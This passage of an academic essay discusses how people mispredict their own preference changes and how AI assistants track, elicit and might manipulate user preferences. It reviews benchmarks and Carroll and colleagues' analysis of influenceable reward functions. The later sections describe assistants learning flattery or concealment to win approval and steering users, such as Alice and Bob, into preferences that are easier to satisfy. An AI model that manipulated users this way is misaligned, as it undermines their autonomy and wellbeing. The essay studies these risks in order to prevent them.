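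Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little in the future. In their study of preferences, 7,130 adults aged 18 to 68 named their favourite type of music, holiday and food, their favourite hobby and their best friend. The researchers randomly assigned some to say whether each answer would have been the same ten years earlier, and others to say whether it would be the same ten years later. They compared each age group's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds' forecasts with 28-year-olds' memories. The forecasters expected fewer changes than the older people remembered. Similar studies of personality (7,519 people) and of values such as success and security (2,717 people) gave the same result.

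People might remember more change than happened, so Quoidbach and colleagues checked their results against a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.52, where a higher number means less change. The correlation was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. So people seem to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, points out that the survey used a different personality questionnaire, which makes this comparison less secure.

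A smaller experiment, with 170 people, measured the mistake in dollars. Some people said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others said what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average and the second $80. Jarrett objects that people know things about their old favourites that they can't know about their current ones. For example, they may have disliked the later albums or already seen the band several times. Unforeseen changes in taste might therefore not fully explain the lower price.

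The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Their best single guess is 50, the average of 35 and 65. A researcher who subtracts the current score from that guess will conclude that this person expects no change, although they expect to move by 15 points. According to the post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data and found that the illusion largely disappeared, though only some of the data allowed a proper test.

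The questions about favourites have a similar weakness. Suppose someone thinks each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. Her best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though she expects two on average. In another survey, Quoidbach and colleagues avoided the problem of direction by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Again, people expected less change than others remembered, but the question is vague.

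An assistant can avoid the problem by asking for probabilities. It can ask how likely the philosopher is to prefer fiddling after two years in Sweden, and how likely after two years in Oxford, rather than whether she will prefer it. It needs both probabilities anyway when her choice affects only how likely she is to develop each taste. Her estimates could still be wrong, but an honest answer of "40%" would no longer be treated as a prediction that her preferences won't change.

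Forecasts of life satisfaction are closer to what the diagonal rule needs, because people making them rate their whole lives. The survey that measured personality twice also asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and predict their rating ten years ahead. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson conclude from these data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that people underestimate how much their own satisfaction will change. Busseri and Harris reply in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) that this is true of only a minority. In their sample of 2,390 people, 36% expected too little change, 38% were accurate to within a point and 26% expected too much.

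Both sides agree that the average change was 0.97 points, larger than the 0.82 people had predicted, but even perfect forecasters could produce this gap. Someone who thinks her rating is equally likely to rise or fall by two points will predict no change and then experience a change of two.

The direction of the errors matters more to the philosopher. Busseri and Harris found that 56% of younger adults and 41% of middle-aged adults were less satisfied than they had predicted, while older people tended to expect too much decline. If she overrates her future in Oxford and Sweden by the same amount, the diagonal rule will still pick the right life, except that she may expect to like a life she would not. If she overrates only the more exciting life, the rule could pick the wrong one. The survey doesn't show which mistake she would make, because each person forecast only the life they expected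 to lead, not two lives they might choose between.

A study closer to the marriage case asked whether people notice how their standards have changed. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences Over 13 Years* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) followed up 204 people from a Berlin speed-dating study they had joined when single. About 13 years later, they again rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner and said how they thought their ideals had changed. The average correlation was 0.42 between early and late ideals, but only 0.20 between perceived and actual change. If people have so little insight into past changes, we shouldn't expect the bachelor to foresee precisely how marriage would alter his standards, although ideals about a partner aren't the same as ideals about marriage.

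Asking friends may not help much, because they may also underestimate how much Sweden would change the philosopher. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else, but data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys showed that it changes about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more.

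Expecting no change can also be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change in either trait. This roughly matches the usual course of development, in which openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, so they may have been relying on a fairly accurate idea of how people develop.

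A better test would follow people through a change they know is coming. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data of this kind in *HorizonBench* from 160 people, who completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences and predicted their later ratings. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and rated six preferences it might affect. By the next survey, 470 of these planned events had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six preferences had shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

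Ratings also drift for no particular reason, so we can't attribute all these shifts to the events. Two weeks is very short compared with a career. But Li and colleagues have released the forecasts and the later ratings, so other researchers can check how well people predict their own preferences around an event they have planned.

### Noticing that a preference has changed

In other work, Li and colleagues tested whether AI assistants notice a change in a user's preferences after it has happened. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice. She mentions the promotion but never says she wants a different style. Later, a model has to choose the response that suits her best from five options, one of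 which fits her old preference.

All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. On average, 29.2% of their wrong answers were outdated preferences, against an expected 25%. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so much of their trouble was working out what the user wanted at all.

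Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't help, and they scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. This is a good reason for an assistant to ask "Has the new job changed what you want from me?" instead of trying to infer the answer. But the researchers supplied the sentence themselves, so the test doesn't show that an assistant would know when to ask.

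The benchmark also treats one new preference as the correct response to each event. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 questions, so the intended changes are plausible. But the real participants' preferences usually didn't shift this much after their planned events, and two people can react differently to the same promotion. An event is evidence about what a person might now want, much as other academics' experiences are evidence about Sweden.

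An assistant can also wrongly conclude that a user's preferences have changed. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), about a tenth of the simulated users have preferences that never change, so it is possible to detect when an assistant makes this mistake. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes users who have different preferences in different settings. For example, someone who likes quiet restaurants with clients and noisy ones with friends hasn't changed her preferences when she books a noisy one.

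Silence is harder to interpret. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which also uses generated conversations, represents the loss of a preference through explicit rejection, reduced interest or behaviour suggesting that it is no longer active. Reduced interest is usually a good sign that a desire conditional on its own persistence has lapsed, but it is a poor guide to ideals. The believer in sacred matrimony may stop talking about marriage for months and still want to be married even if she comes to prefer the single life. An assistant that has asked her whether the wish would lapse can avoid deleting it by mistake.

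*HorizonBench* counts an answer as correct only if it follows the user's current preference. This is a sensible way to test memory, but it assumes that an assistant should always defer to the user's later self. A user who had asked the assistant to hold her to her old preference would want the answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

### When asking shapes the answer

Li and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when they need them. The philosopher may never have considered what she wants if she comes to love fiddling, and may form a view only because the assistant asks. Forming a view this way is fine unless a slightly different question would have led her to the opposite view.

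An assistant might ask what she wants if she finally discovers her passion for music, or what she wants if she becomes infatuated with folk dancing. Both questions suppose that she comes to prefer fiddling, but the first encourages her to defer to that preference and the second encourages her to resist it. A careful assistant would use neutral wording or ask both questions at different times. If her answers differ, it should record that she has no settled view. Asking both would show whether her answer depends on the wording, but it would not detect a bias that every version of the question shares.

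The assistant's training may also lead it to favour certain answers. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that, without special precautions, this can teach a model to win approval by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information. In the interview, such a model might tell the philosopher that her dream of Sweden is brave and treat her pleased reaction as evidence that she wants to go.

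One protection is to have one system ask the questions and another act on the answers. *CAPTURE* describes a study that took a step in this direction. Forty people each had four to six sessions with the same neutral assistant over two to three weeks. The assistant kept no personal profile of them, so none of the systems the researchers planned to compare had influenced the conversations. In the later tests, the researchers counted only the participants' own contributions, not the assistant's, as evidence of their preferences.

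This rule would stop an assistant from recording its own suggestion as the user's preference. But if the assistant has spent weeks praising Swedish village life, the philosopher may say in her own words that she would like to live there. Everyone in the study talked to the same assistant, so the study can't measure how much the assistant affected what people wanted.

To measure that, researchers could randomly assign people facing real choices to a written questionnaire, a neutral interviewer or the assistant they normally use. They could then ask everyone the same questions a month later, without the assistant. If people who had talked to their usual assistant answered differently from the rest, the assistant probably shaped their answers. If the difference was gone a month later, the interview had recorded a passing impression.

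### Changing the user and then pleasing her

Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her original instruction is a non-deferring conditional preference, like a self-binding directive. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly, and she will then be truly satisfied.

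To study such cases, they adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions that may change the state of the world, and a reward function gives each result a number. Their version adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. A reversal is ambiguous in this sense if, as in the career case, each life is open to her and is the best one by the preferences she would have in it.

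The main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. At first he hates the idea and values the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at 100. If we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, exposing him every time gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If the assistant plans more than two steps ahead, this standard rewards it for converting him.

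Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time standard. It resembles Bykvist's diagonalism, and Bykvist could again reply that a theorist should filter out inauthentic attitudes, such as Bob's new ones. But we can't determine from the model's numbers whether Bob's new attitudes are inauthentic because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome.

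They also prove a more general result for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that follows the real-time standard and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Suppose the philosopher would rate each year at 0 in Oxford and 8 in Sweden, and that talking her into moving would cause her 50 points of distress. Her higher ratings in Sweden would make up for the distress within seven years.

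They compare eight standards that an assistant could follow:

| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | Can lock them in, or lead her to a life she will hate |
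| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the assistant | Gives no credit for improving on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, but the assistant may not affect how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence and limits what the assistant can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
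| ParetoUD | All the sets she could have, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Present preferences are a poor guide for an assistant, for a reason familiar from Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

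Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") as a cautious standard. It protects every possible self, but it doesn't help in a reversal. If the philosopher would go to Oxford without the assistant's advice, her academic self would object to Sweden. If she would go to Sweden, her fiddler self would object to Oxford. In either case, the assistant would have to leave her alone.

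Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They base this on an analysis of simple invented examples and leave experiments with real people to future work.

An assistant could ask Alice or Bob in advance what it should do if their preferences change, but the basic model can't represent conditional preferences unless its description of the world includes the person's current preferences. Without that information, a reward function scores the assistant's actions the same way whatever the person prefers at the time. Bob's original preferences rule out conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, and the model can't represent someone who wants them only if he becomes one. Carroll and colleagues note that adding this information wouldn't settle whose evaluation should count. They suggest that a fuller model could let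 people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly.

Even with such a model, deferring preferences could give an assistant permission it shouldn't have. Suppose Anna, who will prefer teaching at Oxford if nobody interferes, tells her assistant that she wants to teach there if she prefers that and to fiddle if she prefers fiddling. An assistant that tries only to comply with these instructions can do so equally well by waiting to see what she prefers or by making her love fiddling and then giving her what she wants.

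Changing her may even score better. Say the assistant has a 60% chance of getting her the Oxford job, and she will have to take the place in Sweden if it fails. Supposing that she prefers Oxford, the conditional desirability of teaching is 6 and that of fiddling is −6. Supposing that she prefers fiddling, the conditional desirability of fiddling is 6. If the assistant wrongly treats these numbers as comparable across the two suppositions, it gets:

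Leave her taste alone: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−6) = 1.2

Make her love fiddling: 6

It should therefore change her. But the subtraction that produced these numbers removed how much Anna minds coming to love fiddling. Her original values for a contented academic (9), a restless fiddler (−3) and a contented fiddler (3) give the opposite answer:

Leave her taste alone: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−3) = 4.2

Make her love fiddling: 3

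The question about ranking across conditions is therefore also a safeguard. Anna's answer shows the assistant that she would rather take her chances. Britt gave the same conditional preferences, but by her original values she favours the change by 9 to −1.8. She might still object to having an assistant bring it about. An interviewer should ask her separately whether the assistant may try to change what she wants, and by what means, because she could enjoy the result without having consented to the method.

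Another safeguard is to judge the assistant's actions by the preferences the user would have had without it, as the natural-shifts standard does. Anna would have preferred Oxford, so making her a contented fiddler would count as −6 and the assistant would gain nothing by changing her. But it is hard to say what someone would have wanted without an assistant she consults every day. If it mentions a fiddle class and she comes to love the instrument over the next three years, the standard may require it to disregard a taste she developed mostly by her own efforts. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, the standard also permits some unwanted influence, since an assistant that follows Derek's natural preferences would still push him into poetry.
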